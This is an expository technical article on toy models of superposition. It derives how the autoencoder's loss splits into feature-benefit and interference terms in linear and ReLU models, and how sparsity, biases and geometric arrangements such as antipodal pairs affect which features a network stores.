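# Splitting the loss of toy models of superposition into feature benefit and interference

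## The toy autoencoder and its loss

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks that researchers train on artificial data to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network's internal activity tracks, such as a curve in one part of an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, so it has m dimensions, and at most m directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features by using directions that overlap.

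The best-known model of this kind comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022). It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the output is from the input. The loss has two parts. One falls as the network represents each feature more fully, and the other rises as features interfere with one another. The balance between them determines which features the trained network represents and which of those share dimensions.

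The toy model is motivated by polysemanticity, which is when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. People who try to reverse-engineer networks would like each neuron to respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't, and in large language models the ones that do seem to be rare. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. The explanation is hard to test on a real network because nobody has a list of the features the network should contain, so nobody can check whether a given direction is one feature or a blend of several. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. Each input is a list of n numbers, each number is a feature by definition, and anyone can check whether the network has stored feature 7 by looking at the weights. However, they call it "very unclear" what carries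 over to real networks.

### Data, network and loss

The artificial data imitate three properties that Elhage and colleagues believe real features have: they occur rarely, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature's density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that it is active (non-zero). In most of the experiments, all features have the same density and occur independently.

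The network squeezes the n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then expands them again:

h = Wx

x' = Wᵀh + b (linear model)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) (ReLU model)

W is a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. Its i-th column, W_i, is the feature vector of feature i, the direction in which the hidden layer stores that feature. If only features 1 and 2 are active, the hidden layer holds x_1W_1 + x_2W_2. The two models differ only in the ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves other values unchanged.

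The decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weights. Elhage and colleagues chose this to make clear which hidden direction belongs to which feature. With separate weights, a feature could enter along one direction and be read out along another. The bias b, one number per output, lets the network output a sensible constant for a feature it has not stored. A negative bias, added before the ReLU, can also remove small amounts of noise.

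The loss is a squared error, averaged over inputs and weighted by feature:

L = average over x of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The importance I_i is a multiplier that the experimenter fixes in advance. It reflects that some features of real data help a task more than others. Only relative importance matters, since multiplying every I_i by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing the best weights.

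### Reading WᵀW

Encoding followed by decoding multiplies the input by WᵀW, a table with n rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is W_i·W_j. Written out for one output, before any ReLU, the reconstruction is

‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the diagonal entry ‖W_i‖². An entry of 1 preserves the value in full, and an entry of 0 removes it. The sum is what the other active features add. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this sum cross-talk, though interference is the more common word. The diagonal therefore shows how fully the network represents each feature, and the off-diagonal entries show how strongly each pair of features interfere. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the whole matrix the "interference matrix" and reports that the diagonal dominates when there is little compression,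 while the off-diagonal entries become substantial when there is a lot.

To copy every input perfectly, WᵀW would have to be the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That is impossible when m is smaller than n, because WᵀW has rank at most m and the identity has rank n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the best available alternative as a low-rank approximation to the identity, and quotes the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result on how close the approximation can be. If all n feature vectors have length 1, at least one pair must have an inner product of size √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more, which is about 0.40 for twenty features in five dimensions. If a network stored all twenty at full length, each feature in that pair, when fully active, would shift the other's output by about 0.4 or more before the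 ReLU, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

Overlap does less harm when few features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as three features, stored in a plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. The two colours are therefore indistinguishable from the hidden layer alone. But if inputs are sparse enough that none contains more than two of the three primaries, the salmon never occurs, and each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour. The autoencoder, with its single linear map and ReLU, may still fail to reconstruct that colour exactly.

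It helps to have a number for how much room a feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. This is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality, and it measures the fraction of a dimension that the feature holds. Three cases fix its meaning.

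- A feature whose vector is orthogonal to all the others contributes the only non-zero term to the sum, namely ‖W_i‖⁴, so C_i = 1.
- An antipodal pair is two features stored in one dimension as opposite vectors, W_j = −W_i. The sum now has two terms of size ‖W_i‖⁴, and each feature has C_i = 1/2.
- An absent feature has W_i = 0, which makes the formula 0/0. Scherlis and colleagues set C_i = 0 here, the value that the formula approaches from almost every direction as the vector shrinks.

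The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so twenty features in five dimensions have an average capacity of at most 1/4. Scherlis and colleagues also interpret C_i as the squared correlation between the true value x_i and the value that WᵀW returns for it. Like a correlation, capacity ignores scale. A feature alone in its dimension with ‖W_i‖² = 0.5 has capacity 1, even though the linear model returns only half its true value. Capacity measures how much features share dimensions, and the loss penalises errors of scale separately.

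### The price of leaving a feature out

Suppose the network does not store feature i, so W_i = 0. Then the input cannot affect output i, which is a constant c. How much loss does this cause?

A feature with density p and activity uniform on [0, 1] has average value p/2 and average square p/3. The expected squared error of the constant guess is therefore

p/3 − cp + c²

which is smallest at c = p/2, the feature's own average. Putting that back in and multiplying by the importance gives the price of omission:

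I(p/3 − p²/4)

The best constant is positive, so a ReLU at the output does not touch it, and the price is the same in the linear and the ReLU model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive a general version for activity with any mean v̄ and variance σ², namely p(v̄² + σ²) − p²v̄², with the best bias at pv̄. Uniform activity on [0, 1] has v̄ = 1/2 and σ² = 1/12, which returns the formula above. (Their own experiments draw activity from [0, 2], which makes every price four times as large.)

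With importance 1, leaving out a feature that is always active adds 1/12, or about 0.083, to the loss. At p = 0.1, leaving it out adds about 0.031, which is more than a third as much even though the feature is active only a tenth as often. This is because the bias helps less when the feature is rare. For a feature that is always active, outputting the average removes three quarters of the error that an output of zero would leave. For a feature that is active one time in ten, the average is 0.05, which is close to useless whether the feature is present or absent, and outputting it removes only 7.5% of the error. As the density p falls from 1, the loss from leaving the feature out rises to a peak of 1/9 at p = 2/3, then declines. For very rare features it is close to Ip/3.

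Importance and density can trade off in the loss from omitting a feature. Omitting an always-active feature of importance 0.37 adds the same loss as omitting a feature of importance 1 and density 0.1. But the first would interfere with its neighbours on every input where they are active, while the second would do so on very few.

A network that avoids all overlap can give m features a dimension each and reconstruct them without error, so its only loss comes from omitting the other n − m. This is the natural baseline. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a closely related model in which all features are equally important and activity is symmetric about zero, so the best constant is zero and no bias is needed. With all weights at zero, the loss is n times the loss from omitting one feature. If the output is linear,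 the weights can reduce this total by at most m times that per-feature loss, however the feature vectors are arranged, so overlap can't bring a linear network's loss below the baseline.

A ReLU network might benefit from representing more than m features. Each feature beyond the m-th can be left out, which adds the loss given above, or represented alongside others, in which case its activity leaks into their outputs and theirs into its own. Including the feature is worthwhile when this interference adds less loss than omitting it would. That should be more likely when features are rarely active. Most of the loss from omitting a feature comes from inputs where it is active, which at p = 0.1 is one input in ten, while two such features are active together on only one input in a hundred.

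### Twenty features in five dimensions

In their first experiment on the model, Elhage and colleagues used n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature matters 30% less than the one before it. They trained a linear model and several ReLU models, each ReLU model on data of a different sparsity. For each feature, they measured the length ‖W_i‖, which is near 1 if the network has stored the feature and near 0 if not, and how far the other feature vectors project onto its direction.

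The linear model keeps the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and drops the other fifteen. If trained well enough, it reaches this solution, the baseline used in the previous paragraphs, at any sparsity. With these importances, the five stored features account for about 83% of the loss of a network that stores no features, so dropping the other fifteen leaves only 17% of that loss.

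On dense data, where every feature is always active, the ReLU model behaves the same way. Its trained weights closely match the calculation. WᵀW has an identity block for the stored features and zeros elsewhere, and the bias is zero for stored features and equal to the feature's expected value for omitted ones.

As sparsity rises, the ReLU model stores more than five features. At first the most important features keep their own dimensions, while less important ones, including some the linear model would have dropped, share dimensions in antipodal pairs. At higher sparsity, sharing spreads to the more important features until every stored feature shares dimensions, more complicated arrangements replace the pairs, and negative biases appear. Elhage and colleagues describe the results of a larger run, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and I_i = 0.9^i, as essentially a rescaled version of the same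 pattern.

The result is easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, repeated this experiment from an early draft of the paper using their own code, so a bug or quirk in one implementation is unlikely to explain the result. Their comments appear alongside the published version.

Below a density of two thirds, greater sparsity reduces the loss from leaving out any feature, which on its own would be a reason to store fewer features. The ReLU model stores more, so the loss from interference must fall faster than the loss from omission. The linear model's solution does not change with sparsity, so there the two losses must shrink in proportion.

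## The linear model: an exact split

In the linear model, the loss splits exactly into two penalties, one for badly represented features and one for interference. A few lines of algebra derive this split and show why sparsity changes only the overall size of the loss here, although it changes much more in the ReLU model.

### Deriving the two terms

Write A for the matrix WᵀW. The error at output j is

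x_j − x'_j = (1 − ‖W_j‖²) x_j − Σ_{i≠j} (W_j·W_i) x_i − b_j

Every feature has a mean μ_i, which is p/2 in the toy data, so the error at output j also has a mean. A constant bias can cancel this mean error, which always lowers the average squared error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bias as b = (1 − A)μ, where 1 is the identity matrix and μ is the list of means. When the stored features have length 1 and do not overlap, this formula gives the biases that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained networks.

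With the best bias in place, the network in effect works on centred features x̃_i = x_i − μ_i, and the error becomes

x_j − x'_j = (1 − ‖W_j‖²) x̃_j − Σ_{i≠j} (W_j·W_i) x̃_i

Now square this and average over inputs. Squaring a sum gives the square of each term plus products of different terms. Each product contains x̃_i x̃_k for two different features, and its average is proportional to their covariance, which is zero if the features are independent. Only the squares survive. If every feature has the same variance V, the average squared error at output j is

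V [ (1 − ‖W_j‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_j·W_i)² ]

Multiplying by the importance I_j and adding up the outputs gives the loss:

L = V [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)² ]

The second sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of features appears twice. Elhage and colleagues write the formula with a "~" instead of an equals sign and leave out V. The formula is an equality when V is included and the bias is the best one. In the toy data, V = p/3 − p²/4. This is also the loss from omitting a feature of importance 1, because the best constant guess leaves the feature's whole variance as error.

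The derivation uses only means, variances and covariances. It doesn't matter that a sparse feature has a large spike of probability at zero and a thin, flat spread above it. Full independence is more than the argument needs, since zero covariance is enough. (If features are correlated, the products no longer average to zero and the formula gains further terms.)

### What each term measures

Elhage and colleagues label the first sum "feature benefit", meaning the value a model gains from representing a feature. The label is confusing because the sum is a penalty that falls as the model gains this benefit. Let s = ‖W_i‖², the fraction of feature i's value that returns at its own output. The penalty (1 − s)² is 1 when the feature is absent and 0 when s = 1. It rises again above s = 1 and is back to 1 at s = 2, where the output is twice what it should be.

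Expanding the square separates the penalty from the benefit:

(1 − s)² = 1 − (2s − s²)

The 1 is the loss from leaving the feature out, and 2s − s² is the benefit in the ordinary sense, the amount by which representing the feature reduces that loss. The benefit has diminishing returns. Returning half of a feature's value (s = 1/2) gives three quarters of the full benefit. Representing two features at half value therefore gives more total benefit than representing one fully, before counting any interference between them.

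Interference is the second sum. A pair of features contributes (I_i + I_j)(W_i·W_j)², and because of the square, the sign of the overlap has no effect. Two features stored as opposite vectors interfere exactly as much as two features stored as the same vector. (This changes once there is a ReLU.)

Elhage and colleagues compare the interference sum with coherence, a measure from compressed sensing, which is the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Coherence is the largest overlap |W_i·W_j|, and the Welch–Rankin bound limits how small it can be. The loss instead sums the squares of all the overlaps, so a large number of small overlaps can raise it more than one large overlap. Guo and colleagues use a matching bound on the average. Among r vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), which is about 0.158 for twenty features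 in five dimensions. With 380 ordered pairs and equal importances, the interference sum is then at least 60, whereas leaving out fifteen of the twenty features adds only 15 to the loss.

### An older energy function

Elhage and colleagues adapted the two-term form from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies how networks without activation functions learn. The simplest network in that paper has one hidden layer, with separate weights into and out of it, and its target need not be a copy of the input. The paper assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), so everything the network can learn is in the correlations between inputs and targets.

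A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, breaks those correlations into independent modes. Each mode α pairs one pattern in the input with one pattern in the target, and its strength s_α is the size of the correlation between them. Let a^α be the weights from input pattern α into the hidden layer, and b^α the weights from the hidden layer to output pattern α. Training by gradient descent then follows the slope of the energy function

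E = (1/2τ) Σ_α (s_α − a^α·b^α)² + (1/2τ) Σ_{α≠β} (a^α·b^β)²

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Saxe and colleagues describe the first sum as cooperation. The two vectors of one mode lengthen each other and turn towards the same direction, until their product reaches s_α. The second sum is competition, a pairwise repulsion that pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles.

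In the linear toy model, the target is the input itself, so with whitened inputs every s_α is 1 and the individual features can serve as the modes. Elhage and colleagues tied the decoder to the encoder, which turns a^α and b^α into a single vector W_i, and weighted the errors by importance. With these changes, a^α·b^α becomes ‖W_i‖² and a^α·b^β becomes W_i·W_j, which gives the formula derived above.

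The formula applies to the sparse features in the experiments, even though these are far from Gaussian and Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that they "leave x Gaussianly distributed as in Saxe". The argument by Saxe and colleagues requires the inputs to be whitened, but not Gaussian. In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues also allow variances to differ, provided the directions of variation in the input line up with those in the task, as they do for an autoencoder.

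The energy function also describes the order in which a network learns. If the vectors of different modes start at right angles, they stay that way, the competition term remains zero, and each mode grows as if it were alone. Saxe and colleagues found that the strength of each mode then follows an S-shaped curve, and that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to s_α. The tied model behaves in a similar way. For a feature at right angles to all the others, gradient descent with very small steps gives

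du/dt = 8 V I_i u(1 − u), where u = ‖W_i‖²

This is again an S-shaped rise from near 0 to 1, at a speed proportional to the feature's importance, so a feature half as important takes twice as long.

### Importance of the receiver, frequency of the sender

Sparsity enters the linear loss only through V. When all features share one density, V multiplies both sums equally, so changing the density scales the loss from omission and the loss from interference by the same factor. This leaves the ranking of different W, and therefore the best W, unchanged. At a density of 0.01, the loss of any given W, with its best bias, is about 25 times smaller than at a density of 1. The only practical difference is that plain gradient descent would need about 25 times as many steps, because V also multiplies the learning rate in the equation above. This may be part of the reason why Elhage and colleagues say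 that the linear solution is independent of sparsity only if one optimises it well enough.

If features differ in density, each has its own variance V_i. The derivation goes through as before and gives

L = Σ_i I_i V_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j V_i (W_j·W_i)²

The first sum pairs each feature's importance with its own variance, while the second pairs it with the variance of a different feature. In the second sum, feature i is the sender, whose activity leaks into another output, and feature j is the receiver, whose output is wrong as a result. The size of the leak depends on the sender's variance and the harm depends on the receiver's importance, but neither depends on how often the receiver is active.

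For rare features, the variance V_i is close to p_i/3, so the sender's frequency p_i can stand in for its variance. This no longer works when p_i is above two thirds, because variance then falls as p_i rises.

Zhao similarly notes that the interference at one output depends on how often the other features are present. He adds that rare features can have nearby directions because they are seldom active together. In the linear model, being seldom active together gives no advantage. When one feature leaks into another's output, it causes error there whenever the first feature is active, including when the second is inactive and its output should be zero.

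The rule also makes some pairings worse than others. The first section described two features whose omission adds the same loss, about 0.031: an always-active feature of importance 0.37, and a feature of importance 1 and density 0.1. If a linear network stores them as opposite vectors of length 1, the leak from the frequent feature onto the important one adds about 0.083 to the loss, and the leak in the other direction adds about 0.011, for a total of 0.095. Two copies of either feature, stored the same way, would add only 0.062. So among features whose omission adds the same loss, an important, rare feature interferes least with another important, rare feature, and much more with an unimportant, frequent one.

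### Why overlap never wins

The smallest example has two features, each with importance 1, and one hidden dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. The table gives the loss in units of V.

| W | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), nothing stored | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0), one feature stored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), both at full length | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/√2, −1/√2), both at reduced length | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

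Storing both features at full length is as bad as storing neither. Shortening the vectors helps, because interference falls quickly while the features keep most of their benefit, but the result only equals that of dropping one feature. For a general W = (w_1, w_2), the two terms add up to

1 + (1 − w_1² − w_2²)²

The total depends only on w_1² + w_2². Its minimum is 1, which it reaches at every point on the circle w_1² + w_2² = 1. The solutions (1, 0) and (1/√2, −1/√2) both lie on that circle, so they have the same linear loss.

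Unequal importance breaks the tie between points on the circle. The loss there is I_1(1 − w_1²) + I_2 w_1², which falls as w_1² grows if feature 1 is more important. The loss is then lowest at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the feature vectors do not overlap. A network that has stored the less important feature can therefore swap it for the other without the loss ever rising. The two feature vectors overlap only during the swap.

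Saxe and colleagues, drawing on 1989 work by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik, describe the weight settings at which the gradient is zero in linear networks with separate encoder and decoder weights. These settings form families, one for each choice of which modes fill the hidden layer. With twenty modes and five hidden dimensions, there are 15,504 families with a full hidden layer. All of them are unstable except the one that keeps the strongest modes, so there are no inferior local minima in which training could get stuck. The theorem does not strictly cover tied weights, but the linear toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained also kept the strongest modes.

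The proof that overlap never helps works for any number of features and any importances, as long as the variances are equal. The expression in square brackets in the loss is a weighted sum of the diagonal entries of (1 − A)²:

L/V = Σ_j I_j [(1 − A)²]_jj

Because W has only m rows, A has rank at most m. It therefore has a kernel, the set of input directions that it maps to zero, of dimension at least n − m. On the kernel, 1 − A leaves every vector as it is, and so does its square. At right angles to the kernel, (1 − A)² has no negative eigenvalues. So if P is the projector onto the kernel, (1 − A)² is at least P, in the sense that their difference has no negative eigenvalues either. Diagonal entries obey the same inequality, which gives

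L/V ≥ Σ_j I_j P_jj

The entry P_jj is the share of feature j that lies in the kernel and is out of the network's reach. It lies between 0 and 1, and all the shares together add up to at least n − m. The sum on the right is smallest when whole shares fall on the least important features, so

L ≥ V × (the sum of the n − m smallest importances)

The baseline from the first section, which gives each of the m most important features its own dimension, reaches this bound, so no arrangement of overlapping vectors can achieve a lower loss.

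When all features are equally important, there are shorter ways to find the minimum loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvalue λ reduces the loss by V(2λ − λ²), which is at most V, and at most m eigenvalues are non-zero. Elhage and colleagues suggest setting the gradient to zero, which gives W(1 − A) = 0. A is then a projector, and the loss is V(n − rank A). Both methods show that the loss is lowest exactly when A is a projector of rank m, whether or not the feature vectors overlap.

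Solutions with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how much their features overlap. Twenty equally important features can share five dimensions evenly, each with ‖W_i‖² = 1/4 and a capacity of 1/4. The feature-benefit term is then 20 × (3/4)² = 11.25 and the interference term is 3.75. They add up to 15, which is also the loss from keeping five features and dropping fifteen. Finding overlapping feature vectors in a trained network is thus not enough to show that the overlap lowered its loss. ReLU networks behave similarly on dense data, where the ReLU makes little difference. Elhage and colleagues report that when features are equally important and always active, the network represents arbitrary directions instead of individual features. A linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis, which keeps the m directions of greatest variance. When all directions have equal variance,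 no choice of m directions is better than another.

Superposition doesn't help the linear model when variances are unequal either. The general loss can be written as the squared distance between a diagonal matrix with entries √(I_i V_i) and a matrix of rank at most m. By the Eckart–Young theorem, that distance is smallest when the second matrix copies the m largest entries and has zeros elsewhere. The best linear model therefore keeps the m features with the largest I_i V_i, which are the ones that would add most to the loss if dropped. The receiver and sender rule determines how much an overlap adds to the loss, but it doesn't affect which features the best linear model keeps.

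The reason for the failure is easiest to see in the pair W = (1, −1). With the best bias, output 1 is x_1 − x_2 + μ_2, so its error is x_2 − μ_2 for any x_1. The network returns feature 1 in full but adds the whole variance of feature 2, and the reverse happens at output 2. Storing the second feature therefore removes V from the loss and adds 2V. At a density of 0.1, feature 1 is zero on nine tenths of the inputs where feature 2 is active. Output 1 should be zero on these inputs, but on most of them it is negative, and a ReLU would replace it with zero.

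## The ReLU model when one feature is active

The algebra that split the linear model's loss doesn't work with a ReLU. When the ReLU sets some outputs to zero, the error depends on which features are active together as well as on their variances. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by how many features are active, an idea they credit to their coauthor Jared Kaplan. On inputs with exactly one active feature, the loss again splits into feature benefit and interference.

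### Sorting the loss

Take any particular set of k features. The probability that these are active and all the others are zero is (1 − S)^k S^(n−k). The average loss is therefore

L = S^n L_0 + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + … + (1 − S)^n L_n

where L_k is a sum over all patterns with k active features. For each pattern, one averages the loss over the values those features can take, and then adds up the averages. L_1 has n patterns and L_2 has n(n − 1)/2. The expansion is exact.

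L_0 is the loss on an input of all zeros. The hidden layer is then zero too, and output i is ReLU(b_i) when it should be 0, so

L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)²

This is a penalty on positive biases. Negative biases add nothing to it.

The penalty matters mainly for features that the network leaves out, because their best output is a small positive constant. For example, a network might leave out one of five features with density 0.05. If every input had exactly one active feature, each feature would be active a fifth of the time, and the best bias for the missing one would be 1/(2n) = 0.1. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) study this kind of data in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* and obtain the same value. With independent features, most inputs are all zeros, and adding L_0 at its proper weight lowers the best bias to about 0.021. The best bias under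 the full loss is p/2 = 0.025.

### The two terms of L_1

Suppose only feature i is active. The hidden layer holds x_iW_i, and output j is ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j). Output i should equal x_i, and every other output should be zero. Squaring the errors, averaging over x_i between 0 and 1, and adding up the n cases gives

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫ (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫ ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

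with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first sum is the feature-benefit term, the error in the active feature's own output. The second is the interference term, the activity that appears at outputs that should be zero. Independence plays no part here, because with a single active feature there are no products of different features to average away.

Elhage and colleagues then set x_i = 1, which removes the integrals and makes the comparison with the linear model easy.

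| | Linear model | ReLU model, one feature fully active |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-benefit term | Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² | Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² |
| Interference term | Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)² | Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)² |

The ReLU hardly changes the feature-benefit term. With zero bias, it does not change the term at all, because the ReLU only changes negative values and ‖W_i‖² is never negative.

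The sign of an overlap doesn't affect the interference term in the linear model, but it does in the ReLU model, where only what remains above zero after adding the bias contributes to the loss. If b_j is zero or negative, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss on these inputs, whatever its size. Elhage and colleagues call such negative interference "free" when one feature is active. A positive overlap can still add to the loss, but a negative bias at the receiving output can reduce or remove that contribution.

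The roles of sender and receiver carry over from the linear model, but the receiver's bias now affects the interference. Output j has only one bias to suppress the leaks from all the other features, and this bias also shifts the output's own signal.

### Arrangements with no interference

An antipodal pair, W = (1, −1) with zero biases, shows the difference most clearly. If only feature 1 is active, the hidden layer holds x_1. Output 1 returns x_1 exactly, and output 2 correctly returns ReLU(−x_1) = 0. The same holds with the features swapped. The overlap is −1, the lowest possible for two unit vectors, yet L_1 is zero. In the linear model, this pair had an interference term of 2 and was no better than storing nothing.

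If three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When only feature i is active, its own output is correct. The other two outputs are −x_i/2 before the ReLU, which sets them to zero, so L_1 is again zero. The linear interference term for the same vectors is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 that leaving out one feature would add.

L_1 is zero for this triangle and also for an antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it. Both arrangements store three features in two dimensions, and the vectors can rotate from one to the other while every angle between them stays at 90 degrees or more, which keeps L_1 at zero. The loss can differ between the two arrangements only on inputs with several active features, because interference then also affects the outputs of active features.

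L_1 can be zero for at most 2m features in m dimensions. Each output must return its own feature exactly at every activity level, which requires ‖W_i‖ = 1 and b_i = 0. With zero bias, no overlap may be positive. At most 2m non-zero vectors can satisfy this, and 2m vectors do so only as m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, for example, the angles between neighbouring vectors add up to 360 degrees, so among five vectors at least one pair must be 72 degrees apart or closer, which makes their overlap positive. Chen and colleagues find zero loss for four features in two dimensions, arranged as a square with lengths of 1 and zero biases. None of the solutions they list for five features has zero loss.

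The limit fits what Elhage and colleagues saw with twenty features in five dimensions, where antipodal pairs appeared first and negative biases later. Five dimensions can hold at most ten features without positive overlaps. A network that stores more must have some positive overlaps, and a negative bias then becomes useful.

L_1 also explains how the loss from interference can fall faster than the loss from omission as p decreases. For rare features, the loss from omission is proportional to p. Negative interference adds no loss until two features are active together, so the resulting loss is proportional to p². Positive interference adds loss whenever the sender is active, so without a bias to suppress it, the resulting loss is proportional to p.

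### What full activity hides

If all biases are zero, setting x_i = 1 only rescales the loss. Every error is proportional to x_i and the average of x_i² is 1/3, so the simplified expression is exactly three times L_1. If biases are not zero, the simplified expression can be far from three times L_1.

When the overlap a is positive and the receiver has a negative bias b between −a and 0, the output stays at zero until x_i reaches −b/a, so the leak appears only at higher activity. Chen and colleagues calculate the integral as (a + b)³/(3a). The simplified expression, divided by three to put it on the same scale, gives (a + b)²/3. For an overlap of 0.3 and a bias of −0.1, the correct value is 0.0089 and the simplified one is 0.0133. The simplified expression overstates the interference here because it is based only on full activity and does not account for the bias removing the leak at weaker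 activity.

The error in the feature-benefit term is more serious. A negative bias also removes the active feature's own output when that feature is weakly active, and setting x_i = 1 hides this loss completely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a construction that illustrates the problem, in which a bias and a change of scale remove interference from a single active feature. Let all feature vectors have length 1, and let c be the largest positive overlap between any two. A bias of −c at every output brings all the interference to zero or below. At full activity, the active feature's own output is then 1 − c, and multiplying WᵀW and the biases by 1/(1 − c) restores it to 1.

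By the simplified expression, this network has no loss at all. The argument works for any number of features, as long as no two point in exactly the same direction, so the expression implies that a plane can hold a thousand features perfectly. The integral gives a more sensible answer. Any activity below c returns as zero, and activity between c and 1 returns too small. The interference term is still zero, but the feature-benefit term is

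c²/3 per feature of importance 1

against 1/3 for leaving the feature out with zero bias. Twenty features evenly spaced around a circle have c = 0.95, so this network still has about 90% of the loss of storing nothing. It responds only to features that are almost fully active.

The same result gives a small loss when the overlaps are small. With c = 0.1, the loss is only 1% of the loss from omitting the feature, no matter how many neighbours have that overlap. In the linear model, each of those neighbours would add to the interference. In L_1, only one feature is active at a time, so one bias can offset the interference from all the neighbours.

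The simplified expression is exact for features that are either 0 or 1, because there is no weak activity to lose. Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume such binary features in their theory, so they consider only which features are active, not how strongly.

### The Thomson problem

Elhage and colleagues note that the interference term resembles the Thomson problem, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a given number of electrons that repel one another on a sphere.

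To turn L_1 into a problem of this kind, they make three assumptions:

- All features are equally important.
- A fixed number of features have vectors of length 1, and all other vectors are zero.
- All biases are zero.

The feature-benefit term is then a constant, because it depends only on how many features are missing. Minimizing the loss therefore means placing points on a sphere in m dimensions so that the interference is as small as possible. Each pair of points adds interference proportional to cos²θ if the angle θ between them is below 90 degrees, and none otherwise.

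Elhage and colleagues call this energy "slightly unusual". Electrons repel at every distance, and their energy grows without limit as they approach each other, whereas feature vectors repel only when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and their energy stays finite even when they coincide. The two problems can therefore have different solutions. Four electrons on a sphere form a regular tetrahedron. Four features in three dimensions can also form a tetrahedron with zero energy, but two antipodal pairs in a plane can have zero energy too. For six points in three dimensions, both problems have the same solution, an octahedron, because three antipodal pairs at right angles are the only arrangement of six features without positive overlaps.

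The assumptions also fix much of what training would otherwise determine. Fixing the number of stored features leaves out whether the benefit of storing another would outweigh the interference it adds. Fixing the biases at zero matters once overlaps are positive. For five features in a pentagon, Chen and colleagues find a best bias of −0.28 and a best length of 1.17, and keeping the bias at 0 and the length at 1 would make the loss four times as large. The analogy is useful for guessing the shape of an arrangement, but it's a poor guide to the arrangement's loss or to how many features a network will store.

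### When one active feature is enough

Elhage and colleagues say that L_0 and L_1 dominate as S approaches 1. This is correct for a fixed number of features n, but a sparsity close to 1 is not enough if n is large. Each pattern in L_2 has p/(1 − p) times the weight of each pattern in L_1, but L_2 has (n − 1)/2 times as many patterns. The average number of active features, np, therefore has to be small.

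| Features n | Density p | Average number active, np | None active | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 20 | almost never | almost never | almost always |
| 400 | 0.000625 | 0.25 | 78% | 19% | 3% |

All four rows have a sparsity of at least 0.95. At a sparsity of 0.95 with five features, inputs with one active feature outnumber inputs with several by about nine to one. With 400 features at the same sparsity, only about one input in 39 million has exactly one active feature. The density, which is one minus the sparsity, would have to fall by a factor of 80 to restore the five-feature proportions.

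Even when np is small, inputs with one active feature may not account for most of the loss. A network that stores all its features in antipodal pairs has L_0 = L_1 = 0, so its entire loss comes from the rare inputs with two or more active features. L_1 explains why this arrangement is good, but it doesn't determine how large the remaining loss is.

Elhage and colleagues answer the worry about large n by pointing out that each feature in their trained networks often interferes with only a few others. Several interferences are therefore less likely to add up at the same output, which makes L_1 more important relative to the later terms.

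Suppose the stored features fall into groups, and vectors from different groups are at right angles. Each output then depends only on features in its own group, so the loss is exactly the sum of the groups' losses, and each group behaves as a small toy model of its own. The group size times p now has to be small, rather than np.

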